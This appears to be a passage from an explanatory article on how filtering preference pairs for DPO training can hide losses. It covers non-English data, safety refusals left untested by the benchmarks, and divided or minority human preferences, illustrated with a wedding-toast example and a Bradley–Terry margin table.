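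Some losses would not show up on these 14 benchmarks, which are in English and don't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. About 12% of TuluDPO is in other languages, mainly French and German, and in the researchers' safety ratings only 2–5% of each dataset is anything other than safe. UltraMix's recipe doesn't use the language or safety labels, because earlier work had found no strong link between them and benchmark performance. A developer who needs a model to work in other languages or refuse dangerous requests would have to count the relevant pairs before and after filtering, and test for that ability separately.

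### When people disagree

Filters can also remove real differences in taste. If 1,000 people split 60 to 40 over two wedding toasts, a filter that drops small margins may discard the pair even though the reward model has learned the vote correctly.

| Filter | Labels for funny | Labels for solemn | Bradley–Terry margin for funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 0.41 |
| Drop pairs that the reward model contradicts | 600 | 0 | Infinite |
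| Keep only margins above 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

The stricter filter removes every pair on the subject, so the policy keeps its existing style. The milder one does more harm here, because it turns a divided vote into a unanimous one and DPO then keeps widening the gap. Yet this kind of filter improved benchmark scores on all five of Djuhera and colleagues' datasets. Those benchmarks reward correct answers, so they would not show that a model had stopped writing solemn toasts.

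Margin filtering is even more likely to discard strong minority preferences. If one person in ten strongly prefers formal replies, a reward model trained on everyone's labels will give that person's pairs large negative margins, just as it would if the labels were mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues cite human agreement of only 59–68% for UltraFeedback, which leaves room for many errors and many real differences in taste. Margins can't be used to distinguish the two, but asking the same people again would help, since a careless error should often disappear the second time and a stable preference should not.
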